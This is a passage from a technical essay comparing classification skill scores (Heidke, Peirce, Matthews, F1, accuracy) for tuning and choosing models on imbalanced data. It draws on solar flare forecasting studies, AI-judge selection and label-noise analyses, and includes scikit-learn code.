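4. Compare the leading candidates with a paired bootstrap that draws whole clusters. If the interval for the difference includes zero, take the simpler or cheaper model.
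5. Score the selected model once on the test period.

Because scikit-learn usually defaults to accuracy for classifiers, developers have to specify the Heidke score themselves. It is available as scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score*, and scikit-learn's *make_scorer* turns it into a scoring function:

```python
from sklearn.metrics import cohen_kappa_score, make_scorer
from sklearn.model_selection import GridSearchCV, LeaveOneGroupOut

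search = GridSearchCV(model, grid, cv=LeaveOneGroupOut(),
                      scoring=make_scorer(cohen_kappa_score))
search.fit(X, y, groups=period)
```

This code holds out one period at a time and averages the scores. Kappa is undefined for a candidate that makes no errors in a period without events. By default, scikit-learn then returns "not a number", which makes the candidate's average undefined too, while a candidate with one false alarm in that period keeps a valid average. Since version 1.9, developers can choose a replacement value with `replace_undefined_by`, but any value is arbitrary. Pooling avoids the problem as long as there are events somewhere in the data:

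```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.base import clone
from sklearn.model_selection import ParameterGrid, cross_val_predict

weights = np.where(y == 1, 1.0, w)   # w = 1 if nobody thinned the data

def pooled_hss(params):
    candidate = clone(model).set_params(**params)
    labels = cross_val_predict(candidate, X, y, groups=period,
                               cv=LeaveOneGroupOut())
    return cohen_kappa_score(y, labels, sample_weight=weights)

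best = max(ParameterGrid(grid), key=pooled_hss)
```

The weights here affect only the score, not the fitted models. Developers who prefer the built-in grid search have to route the weights to the scoring function themselves. scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), which was still in development in November, adds a setting that routes them automatically. The setting also routes weights to training for models that accept them, which would change the candidates as well as their scores.

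## Experiments on hyperparameter tuning

A developer could measure how much the tuning score matters by fitting one set of candidates, selecting one by accuracy and another by the Heidke score, and comparing the two on new data. Flare forecasters have usually replaced accuracy without making this comparison. Their experiments do show which settings a skill score leads to, and in one case they tuned the same model for two different skill scores.

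### A flare search scored by the Heidke score

Ji and colleagues wanted "all-clear" forecasts, which reliably predict that no major flare is coming. They used a Time Series Forest, a random forest adapted to measurements taken over time. It picks random intervals within each 12-hour window, calculates the mean, standard deviation and slope of the measurements in each interval, and trains its trees on the results. They used two of the 24 measurements in their dataset for each solar region: the total magnetic flux, and the flux near the line where the field's direction reverses.

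The data cover May 2010 to August 2018 and are divided into five periods with roughly equal numbers of major flares. Ji and colleagues trained on thinned data from the first three periods and tested on full data from later ones. In a grid search, they varied the number of trees (100, 500 or 1,000), the maximum tree depth, and the relative weights of flares and non-flares in training. They split the cross-validation folds by period and ranked the candidates by Heidke score.

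Forests of 100 trees did about as well as forests of 500 or 1,000, so using 100 saves a lot of computing time. Heidke scores were highest when a flare counted one to two times as much as a non-flare in training. Tree depth made a slight difference, and deeper trees weren't always better.

The result for the number of trees makes sense, because extra trees make a forest's votes steadier without pushing it towards more or fewer alarms. Class weights do affect how often it raises an alarm, so a different scoring function would probably have changed them more than the other two settings.

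Ji and colleagues ran no hyperparameter search scored by accuracy, so their study shows how to replace accuracy but not how large the effect is. They point out that the best settings could change with another score.

The same paper compares the forest with three simpler models. The last column here follows from the published rates:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce | Heidke | Implied base rate |
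|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.80 | 0.109 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.089 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 0.067 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 1.4% |
| Time Series Forest | 0.89 | 0.135 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 13% |

The decision tree has a much higher Peirce score than the support vector machine and a slightly lower Heidke score. In 10,000 cases that include 150 flares, the tree would catch about 33 more flares and raise about 410 more false alarms.

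The forest has the highest published Heidke and Peirce scores, but its figures don't match the test set used for the other models. They imply a base rate of 13%, which matches the thinned data. At the full data's base rate of 1.5%, a model with the forest's hit rate and false-alarm rate would have a Heidke score of 0.14, the lowest of the four, and a precision of 0.09 instead of the published 0.50. It would still have the highest Peirce score. The paper's most striking Heidke result therefore probably comes from easier test data, and a search that scored all four models on the full data might not have selected the forest.

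### What tuning by the Peirce score does to false alarms

Deshmukh, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Solar-Flare Forecasting*, used the Peirce score in a much larger set of searches. They compared four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network that takes sequences of measurements as input, each with three sets of input features. About 1.3% of their cases were positive. They randomly split 3,872 solar regions into training and test data ten times, keeping all images of a region in the same set. For each model, feature set and split, a Bayesian search tried 40 combinations of settings, including the class weights, and scored each combination by its mean over five folds. Each search therefore required 200 fitted models, and the main comparison required 120 searches.

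The tuned models had Peirce scores of 0.75 to 0.79 on the test data, but Heidke scores of only 0.11 to 0.13. They forecast 11 to 14 times as many flares as occurred. For logistic regression with the standard magnetic features, the published averages imply a hit rate of about 0.92 and a precision of about 0.08, meaning about 11 of every 12 alarms were false. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the Peirce score can have this effect.

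The imbalance between alarms and flares grew when they shortened the forecast window for logistic regression:

| Forecast window | Accuracy | Peirce | Heidke | Flares forecast for each that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 11 |
| 12 hours | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 6 hours | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 25 |
| 3 hours | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 33 |

A shorter window lowers the base rate, which raises the Peirce score's weight on a miss. With a 24-hour window, one miss counts as much as about 78 false alarms. With a three-hour window, the results imply a base rate of around 0.2%, so one miss outweighs 400 false alarms, although missing a flare is no more harmful than it was at 24 hours.

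Their main conclusion, that simpler models do slightly better, also depends on which score is used. With the standard features, a forest of extremely randomised trees tied for the highest Peirce score (0.79) but had one of the two lowest Heidke scores (0.11). The sequence-reading network had the lowest Peirce score (0.75) and the second-highest Heidke score (0.12). The differences in Heidke score are no larger than the variation between splits, so the models perform about equally on that measure.

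Selection by the Peirce score remains current practice. Riggi, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models*, adapted three large pretrained models to flare forecasting. One reads single magnetic images, another reads sequences of images, and the third reads X-ray measurements. After each pass through the training data, they calculated the Peirce score on validation data, and they kept the version of the model that scored highest. They then looked for a better threshold than 0.5, again by the Peirce score. Moving to that threshold had these effects on the test data:

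| Model | Peirce at 0.5 | Peirce at tuned threshold | Heidke at 0.5 | Heidke at tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.646 | 0.671 | 0.261 | 0.235 |
| Image sequences | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| X-ray measurements | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.691 | 0.683 |

For all three models, the Peirce score rose and the Heidke score fell. Each change is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the consistent direction is still informative because the fitted models are the same at both thresholds. The changes might have been larger if Riggi and colleagues hadn't also required a precision of at least 0.15 on the validation data, which rules out thresholds with more than about six false alarms per hit. Such a limit seems a sensible precaution when tuning by the Peirce score, and forecasters can base it on how many false alarms their users will tolerate.

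### The same model tuned for two scores

Bobra and Couvidat tuned one support vector machine twice, once for the Heidke score and once for the Peirce score. They could set a higher training penalty for errors on flares than for errors on quiet regions. The version with the best Heidke score had a penalty ratio of 2, and the version with the best Peirce score had a ratio of 15. These are their results for 24-hour forecasts, averaged over 1,000 random divisions of the data into training and test sets:

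| | Tuned for Heidke | Tuned for Peirce |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty ratio | 2 | 15 |
| Hit rate | 0.627 | 0.832 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| Precision | 0.690 | 0.417 |
| Accuracy | 0.962 | 0.924 |
| Heidke score | 0.636 | 0.517 |
| Peirce score | 0.610 | 0.761 |

These differences are large, with both skill scores changing by about three times their standard deviation across divisions. At these rates, the Peirce version would catch 62 more of the 303 flares in the catalogue and raise 270 more false alarms over the 5,000 quiet examples, or about 4.3 for each extra flare. It is therefore the better version for anyone who thinks a missed flare is worse than that many false alarms.

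Bobra and Couvidat's penalty ratios, 2 for the Heidke score and 15 for the Peirce score, agree well with the threshold formulas. At a base rate s of 5.7% and a Heidke score of 0.636, the best Heidke threshold is s + 0.636 × (1/2 − s), or 0.34, which makes one miss count as much as 1.95 false alarms. The Peirce score makes one miss count as much as 16.5. A support vector machine's penalties don't correspond exactly to how much each error counts, so the close match is partly luck, but the theory seems to predict roughly which penalty ratio each score will favor.

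Deshmukh and colleagues warn that tuning by accuracy on highly imbalanced data would lead models to default to never forecasting a flare. Bobra and Couvidat didn't tune for accuracy, but their table shows that this wouldn't have happened on their data. Never forecasting a flare would have been 94.3% accurate. The Heidke version was 96.2% accurate, so a search by accuracy would have ranked it above both the constant forecast and the Peirce version. Such a search favors the constant forecast only when no candidate's flare forecasts are right more than half the time. That may well be the case on Deshmukh and colleagues' data, where flares are rarer. At a base rate of 1.3%, the precision of the Heidke version would fall from 0.69 to about 0.33.

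Bobra and Couvidat describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set, so the scores in both columns may be slightly too high. Random division could also put examples from the same solar region in both sets. Neither problem obviously favours one version over the other, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than the scores.

### A composite of the two scores

Some flare forecasters now combine PSS and HSS instead of choosing one. *Ordinal Encoding as a Regularizer in Binary Loss for Solar Flare Prediction* (Pandey, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the two scores, √(PSS × HSS), as its main measure, and sets it to zero if either score is negative. The paper combines them because selecting a model by two separate scores requires giving one priority.

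They used it to compare a neural network trained with a standard loss and one trained with a modified loss, which penalises errors more heavily for flares close to the boundary between major and minor. The scores in this table are recalculated from their test counts:

| | Standard loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 2,173 positives | 1,548 | 1,446 |
| False alarms, out of 110,702 negatives | 5,429 | 4,460 |
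| Peirce score | 0.663 | 0.625 |
| Heidke score | 0.318 | 0.339 |
| Composite score | 0.460 | 0.461 |

The Peirce score favours the standard loss and the Heidke score the modified one. Pandey and colleagues report composite scores of 0.45 and 0.46, which looks like a small improvement, but the counts give a tie for practical purposes. (On their validation data the modified loss had a clearer lead, 0.45 to 0.41.)

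The composite still sets a relative weight for misses and false alarms, which the steps used earlier for the Heidke score can reveal. Let N = a/n − rs and D = s + (1−2s)r. The Peirce score is proportional to N, and the Heidke score is 2N/D, so the composite is proportional to N/√D. Relabelling a case from negative to positive adds (p−s)/n to N on average and (1−2s)/n to D. The composite rises if (p−s)/N is larger than (1−2s)/(2D), which rearranges to

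p > s + (HSS/2) × (1/2 − s)

The composite's best threshold therefore exceeds the base rate by half the amount the Heidke formula gives when the HSS is calculated at that same threshold. For the bell-curve model with 2% positives, the best threshold is about 0.12. One miss then counts as much as about seven false alarms, compared with about three under the Heidke score and 49 under the Peirce score.

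On Pandey and colleagues' test data, the composite weights one miss about as heavily as nine false alarms. The model trained with the standard loss raises 9.5 extra false alarms for each extra hit, so the two models tie. For many users, a weight of seven or nine false alarms per miss may be more reasonable than three or 49, but the geometric mean produces that weight without any information about those users.

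### Accuracy compared with other objectives

Benchmarks outside flare forecasting often tune every method by one score. A typical example is *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), which covers emergency and critical care data. It ran 100 tuning trials for each model on each dataset, with five-fold cross-validation, and scored every trial by F1. Using one score treats the methods alike, but the results can't show what a search by accuracy would have selected.

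Some validation sets may also be too small for the choice of score to matter much. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs 20 trials per method and sets aside 20% of each dataset for testing and 10% of the rest for choosing settings. In a dataset of 1,000 cases with 50 positives, that would leave 80 validation cases, about four of them positive. Detecting one more positive would raise the hit rate by 25 percentage points, so chance could easily determine which settings are chosen under any score. The benchmark repeats the process with five random seeds, which makes the reported averages more stable but not the individual choices of settings.

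Other researchers have changed what a model is trained to maximise, rather than how to choose between trained models. Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*, built a training loss from the Peirce score and compared it with a common loss, both weighted and unweighted. Only the losses that balanced the two classes gave steady results as the events became rarer, from the heaviest 5% of rainfall to the heaviest 0.1%. But the researchers judged the results by the Peirce score, which balances the classes in the same way, so a different measure might not show the same advantage.

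Tu, Fan and Wu (2026), in *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, did include accuracy. Most algorithms grow a decision tree one split at a time. Theirs searches over whole trees, here up to five levels deep, for the one with the highest accuracy, F1 or Matthews coefficient on the training data. These are the average test results on 18 datasets:

| Trained to maximise | Test accuracy | Test F1 | Test Matthews coefficient |
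|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.808 | 0.717 | 0.551 |
| F1 | 0.805 | 0.760 | 0.554 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.575 |

Replacing accuracy with F1 raised the average F1 by 0.043 and barely lowered accuracy, but over 60% of that gain comes from a single dataset, *yeast*. There, the tree trained for accuracy had an F1 of 0.085 and the one trained for F1 had 0.563, though their accuracies were nearly the same, at 0.709 and 0.704. On four of the other datasets, all three objectives gave identical results. Replacing accuracy therefore often seems to make no difference, but occasionally it produces a model that finds the positives when the model trained for accuracy doesn't.

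Training for a score also doesn't guarantee a better value of that score on new data. On the *heart* dataset, the tree trained for accuracy had a higher test F1 than the tree trained for F1 (0.826 versus 0.745). Overfitting may explain some of these cases, and an incomplete search others. In a separate speed test, Tu and colleagues could prove within 15 minutes that they had found the best tree for F1 on only six of the 18 datasets.

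On the *german* dataset, the tree trained for F1 had an accuracy of 0.740, an F1 of 0.851 and a Matthews coefficient of zero. A model gets these scores by labelling every case positive when 74% of cases are positive. The tree trained for accuracy had a slightly lower F1 (0.846) but at least some skill. Labelling every case positive gives a Heidke score of zero, so a search using that score would have selected the tree trained for accuracy. F1 is a good stand-in for the Heidke score only when positives are rare, so these results are at best a rough guide to tuning by the Heidke score.

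## Experiments on ranking and choosing finished models

People also use these scores to choose between models that others have already trained, such as competition entries or AI judges. Several studies have measured how often the scores disagree about such models. A few have also checked which choice was better, although their definitions of "better" differ.

### Choosing an AI judge

Companies use AI judges to compare other models. If a judge marks 4% of one assistant's answers as policy violations and 6% of another's, the first assistant looks safer. Developers choose the judge by testing candidates on a "golden set" of answers whose correct labels they already know. Golden sets are usually imbalanced, because violations are rare and expensive to collect. (If the judge instead picks the better of two answers, the labels are balanced and Collot and colleagues accept accuracy as a score.)

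Their case for the Peirce score starts from what a judge does to a violation rate. If a share x of an assistant's answers are violations, the judge marks a share Hx + F(1−x). If a second assistant's true rate is higher by Δx, the judge's figure is higher by

(H−F)Δx

A judge with a hit rate H of 0.76 and a false alarm rate F of 0.15 shrinks a true difference of ten percentage points to about six, because the difference is multiplied by H−F. This factor is the Peirce score, so the paper recommends choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as the Peirce score.

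They give two examples from their own work, each with a golden set of 1,000 answers. Violations make up 8.3% of the answers in the first example (judges A and B) and 20% in the second (judges here called C and D). The Heidke and Matthews scores in this table are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
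| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 | 20 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Peirce score | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Heidke score | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Collot and colleagues consider A and C the right choices. Accuracy selects B and D instead, and F1 also selects B in the first example. The Heidke score selects B in the first example, as accuracy does, and C in the second, as the Peirce score does. Judge A raises four extra false alarms for each extra violation it catches compared with B, and given B's Heidke score, switching to A would improve the score only if that ratio were below 2.9. Judge C's ratio compared with D is only two, which is below the limit of 2.5 for that example.

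The goal here is to rank assistants correctly, so it should be possible to work out which judge does that best without estimating how serious the errors are.

### What the slope leaves out

The factor H−F shows how large a difference the judge will report, but not how much that difference will vary by chance. If the judge marks a share r of m answers, the standard deviation of that share is √(r(1−r)/m). How clearly a judge separates two similar assistants therefore depends on

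(H−F) / √(r(1−r))

Multiplying this by √(s(1−s)) gives exactly the Matthews coefficient, and that factor is the same for every judge tested on one golden set. So if the assistants violate the policy about as often as the answers in the golden set do, the judge with the highest Matthews coefficient is the best at telling the assistants apart. In the second example that judge is D, which using balanced accuracy would reject.

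Suppose two assistants have true violation rates of 18% and 22%, and each judge labels 2,000 answers from each assistant. Judge C would mark about 6.6% and 7.5% of the answers as violations, and D would mark about 3.6% and 4.4%. C's gap is slightly wider (0.9 points instead of 0.8), but its standard deviation is 0.81 points, compared with 0.62 for D, so C would put the assistants in the right order about 87% of the time and D about 90%. With unlimited answers, any judge with H above F, including both C and D, would always get the order right.

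Judges A and B are almost equally good at separating assistants with violation rates near 8.3%. If violations are much rarer, most of the answers that either judge marks are false alarms, so B's lower false-alarm rate matters more. B separates assistants slightly better than A at a violation rate of about 1%, while A is clearly better at 50%.

The slope matters more when the errors are systematic. Collot and colleagues assume that a judge has the same H and F for every assistant, but they acknowledge that some judges favour answers from models related to themselves. If judge A's false-alarm rate were two points higher for one assistant than for another, that assistant's measured violation rate would rise as much as if its true rate had risen by three points. The same bias in a judge with a smaller slope would mislead users more. Comparing H and F separately for each assistant in the golden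 set can reveal this problem, which no score calculated from a single table can do.

On the first golden set, A marks 19.6% of answers as violations and B marks 11.6%, but only 8.3% are violations. These overestimates matter when the goal is to measure the violation rate itself rather than to find which assistant has the lower one. B is closer, but correcting either figure by subtracting F and dividing by H−F is better than using B's figure uncorrected. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of H and F, and with 83 violations the estimate of H is uncertain by about ten points either way.

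### A simulation of 100,000 choices

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. They drew each judge's H and F independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and gave five assistants true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of assistants correctly. They then used each score to choose a judge on a simulated golden set.

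| Score used to choose | Found the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

For this run, the paper's main text gives 200 answers per assistant and 800 golden labels, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each. Balanced accuracy stayed ahead when these numbers varied, and increasing the golden set beyond one or two thousand labels helped little. Accuracy's loss more than doubled when violations in the golden set were very rare (0.5% to 5%) rather than common (30% to 70%).

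The result is less impressive than it looks, because half of the judges drawn this way have a higher false-alarm rate than hit rate. Such judges tend to rank assistants backwards, and nobody would shortlist one, but accuracy can still choose one. At a base rate of 8.3%, a judge with a hit rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.83, while a good judge with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 has 0.81. Balanced accuracy avoids this mistake, apart from sampling error, so some of its lead must come from this. Only about 13% of the simulated judges would beat chance with a false-alarm rate no higher than that of judge A, which has the highest false-alarm rate of the four real judges.

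The Heidke score and the Matthews coefficient would also avoid this mistake, but the simulation included neither. It also measures success on a task where H−F determines the size of the signal, so it was likely to favour balanced accuracy. The simulation is good evidence against using accuracy or F1 to choose between judges of widely varying quality, but it provides no evidence that balanced accuracy is better than the Heidke score when all the judges are reasonably good.

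### How often scores name different winners

Guillén-Teruel, Caracena and colleagues (2025), in *FILM*, counted disagreements between eight scores, including accuracy, kappa, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient. They trained models on seven datasets with various methods for handling imbalance, such as SMOTE, and recorded which method won on each score. With random forests trained on the records of 86,867 COVID-19 patients, 1.3% of them in the rare class, two scores had different winners 66% of the time on average. With logistic regression on the Phoneme dataset, where about 29% of cases are in the rare class, the average was 52%.

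These two figures do not isolate the effect of rarity, because Guillén-Teruel and colleagues resampled each dataset to several base rates, up to 40%, and the figures come from different kinds of model. The figures' 99% confidence intervals also overlap (52% to 79% and 39% to 66%). The methods differ partly in how readily they make a model raise an alarm, so some of the disagreement would probably disappear if each model had its own best threshold for each score. Two winners picked at random from the seven methods would differ about 86% of the time.

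Guillén-Teruel and colleagues conclude that none of the eight scores can be relied on to choose a method, and propose a weighted sum of them. A score gets less weight the more closely its value follows the base rate, the share of cases in the rare class. On the patient records, this weighting would favour balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve over kappa and F1, whose values changed much more with the base rate. But when all the models are tested on the same data, this is a weak reason to give a score less weight. The team used kappa to tune their random forests because they thought it offered a better compromise between simplicity and sensitivity to the base rate.

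### How many pairs of models change places

Counting only winners ignores how the other models rank. Piérard and colleagues counted the pairs of models that precision and recall order differently. Kendall's rank correlation is based on this count, and they knew of no earlier study that had used it to compare classification scores. They took published results for 53 videos, each processed by about 60 methods for deciding which pixels belong to moving objects. Precision and recall ordered 38% of the pairs differently on average, ranging from 18% to 66% across videos.

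These results also roughly indicate how often the Heidke and Peirce scores would disagree. Moving pixels made up 6.9% of one video and only 0.08% of another, and over 99% of the methods' results had a false-alarm rate (F) below the base rate. When F is that small, the Peirce score, H−F, is almost equal to recall (H), so it ranks methods nearly as recall does. The Heidke score ranks them nearly as F1 does.

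When precision and recall rank a pair the same way, F1 does too. On the 38% of pairs where they disagree, F1 agrees with one and disagrees with the other. A ranking halfway between precision and recall would disagree with each on 19% of all pairs. Piérard and colleagues found that F1 differs from this halfway ranking on about 22% of the disputed pairs, or roughly 8% of all pairs. F1 and recall must therefore disagree on between 11% and 27% of pairs on average, and so, approximately, must the Heidke and Peirce scores.

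A calculation gives a similar figure. Piérard and colleagues expect serious competition entries to have a false-alarm rate below the base rate and a hit rate above it. If models are spread evenly over that part of the ROC plane and positives are very rare, the formulas for the scores give these results:

| Scores | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and Peirce | 25% |
| Accuracy and Heidke | 15% |
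| Heidke and Peirce | 10% |

The first figure is the sum of the other two because the Heidke score's trade-off between hits and false alarms always lies between those of accuracy and the Peirce score. Real disagreement is probably higher than calculated, because real methods often gain hits by accepting more false alarms, and these are the cases in which scores can disagree. The same calculation predicts that precision and recall will disagree on 25% of pairs, but Piérard and colleagues found that they disagreed on 38% in the videos.

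### A ranking halfway between two others

In their later paper on trade-offs between scores, Piérard and colleagues studied four sets of real results. Two contain the same ten entries in a contest to detect illegal waste dumping, scored once on the training data and once on the test data. Half the cases in each set are positive, so accuracy, the Heidke score and the Peirce score must rank the entries identically. The third set has results for 57 methods on one of the videos, where 1.2% of pixels are positive.

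The fourth experiment is in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Understanding Performances of Two-Class Classifiers* by Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024). They took 74 models that label every pixel of a street scene and grouped the labels into foreground, such as people and cars, and background. Foreground made up 12.4% of the test data. For 31 of the models, they also compared the field's usual score, the Jaccard index averaged over the classes, with the scores on their map. The usual score's ranking of the models agreed best with the rankings from scores that weight misses more heavily than false alarms.

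For each set, Piérard and colleagues looked for the score whose ranking lies halfway between ranking by hit rate and ranking by false-alarm rate, measuring distance by the number of pairs that change places. For models in the part of the ROC plane where they expect competition entries to be, this score was close to plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy, even though balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight. The two imbalanced sets of real results fitted this pattern.

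This is because such models differ much more in H than in F. At a base rate of 12.4%, F can vary by 12.4 percentage points and H by 87.6. Accuracy weights F about seven times as heavily as H, which cancels out the difference in range. Balanced accuracy weights them equally, so differences in H largely decide the ranking.

This defence of accuracy is interesting but limited. A competition organiser who knows nothing about the users might reasonably want a ranking that reflects both kinds of performance equally. But a ranking's position halfway between two others does not measure harm, and adding a few models with high false-alarm rates would move the halfway point without changing anyone's needs.

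### Whether one score makes better choices

Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, tested how well classifiers chosen using different scores perform on test data. The study covers 18 settings, with between 0.5% and 37.3% of cases positive. In each, Canay split the data 12 ways and trained the same three logistic regressions and two boosted-tree models as candidates. Canay used each of seven scores to choose a candidate on validation data, then measured the chosen candidate's Matthews coefficient on test data, always using the threshold that had maximised its coefficient on the validation data.

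| Score used to choose | Mean Matthews coefficient on test data | Consistency across splits |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at its best threshold | 0.564 | 0.44 |
| Matthews coefficient at its best threshold | 0.563 | 0.46 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.563 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.560 | 0.52 |
| SoftMCC | 0.558 | 0.66 |
| Matthews coefficient at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.41 |

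SoftMCC is a version of the Matthews coefficient that needs no threshold. A case with a stated probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive prediction and 0.3 of a negative one. If the probabilities are reliable, their average equals the base rate, and SoftMCC equals the Brier score rescaled so that a model that always states the base rate scores 0. Versions of the Heidke and Peirce scores built in the same way would equal it too, because all three formulas give the same value when the average prediction equals the base rate. With reliable probabilities, the three scores can therefore disagree only after someone sets a threshold.

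The scores often selected different candidates. SoftMCC agreed most closely with the Brier score, but the two still differed in 62 of the 216 splits (29%). Against each of the other five scores, SoftMCC's choice led to a different test result in at least 46% of splits. Yet the averages in the table differ by no more than 0.011, and a test across the 18 settings found no clear difference between the scores (p = 0.12). Choosing by F1 gave a marginally higher Matthews coefficient than choosing by the Matthews coefficient itself.

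Part of the reason is visible in the last column. Its value would be 1 if a score put the five candidates in the same order on every split, and close to 0 if the orders were unrelated. A value of 0.46 means that the rankings from two splits have an average correlation of only about 0.4, so the same score often ranks the candidates differently when the data are split differently. One setting has 52 positives in 4,000 cases, which leaves about 12 positives for validation. An earlier run on another type of computer also selected some different candidates, and test results differed by up to 0.38.

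SoftMCC was more consistent but did not lead to better choices, which suggests that stability is not a merit in itself. The study is a limited test of scores, though, because giving every candidate its own threshold removes one of the main ways in which scores can disagree, and five candidates of two types leave few opportunities for other disagreements. Canay also left out accuracy and the Heidke score, and judged every choice by the Matthews coefficient. Someone who weighs misses and false alarms differently might find larger differences between the same choices.

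Huayanay, Bazan and Russo (2025), in *Performance of evaluation metrics for classification in imbalanced data*, simulated imbalanced data and tested how well 12 scores, including kappa, selected an adequate model. Kappa, the Matthews coefficient and the G-mean (the geometric mean of H and 1−F) consistently did well. Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve did poorly in every scenario, and results for the other seven scores varied.

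This directly supports preferring kappa to accuracy, but not preferring it to the Peirce score. The G-mean also did well, and like the Peirce score it depends only on H and F, not on the base rate. Selecting an adequate model is also a different aim from reducing the harm that errors cause.

### Errors in the test labels

All of these comparisons treat the test labels as correct. Gaudreault and Branco (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Performance Assessment for Imbalanced Classification*, studied how imbalance and noise affect the choice of score. They recommend using several different kinds of score, and prefer the Matthews coefficient and a version of the area under the precision-recall curve to similar measures. They advise against F1 and the G-mean where labels are likely to contain errors.

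The formulas support their view of F1 and the Matthews coefficient, at least for labeling errors that are unrelated to what the models predict. Because some cases labeled positive are really negative, and vice versa, a model's apparent hit rate and apparent false-alarm rate are both weighted averages of H and F, with different weights. The gap between them is the same fraction of H−F for every model, so on average the Peirce score still ranks the models correctly. The Matthews coefficient does too, because it divides H−F by √(r(1−r)), and r doesn't depend on the labels. F1 and the Heidke score also use the base rate, which the errors change, so their rankings can change.

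Models B and Z, from the example of thinned validation data, show the effect. On 10,000 cases with 200 positives, B has 110 hits and 130 false alarms, and Z has 150 hits and 392 false alarms. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of the negatives as positive, the number of apparent positives rises to 690.

| | B, correct labels | Z, correct labels | B, with errors | Z, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
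| Heidke score | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Peirce score | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

With the label errors, the Heidke score and F1 favor Z instead of B, while the other two scores rank the models as before. Because positives are so rare, a 5% error rate makes 71% of the apparent positives wrong. Checking a sample of the positive labels by hand would quickly reveal this, and it would also help with errors that are not random. Annotators tend to mislabel difficult cases, which models also tend to get wrong, and then none of the four scores is sure to rank the models correctly.
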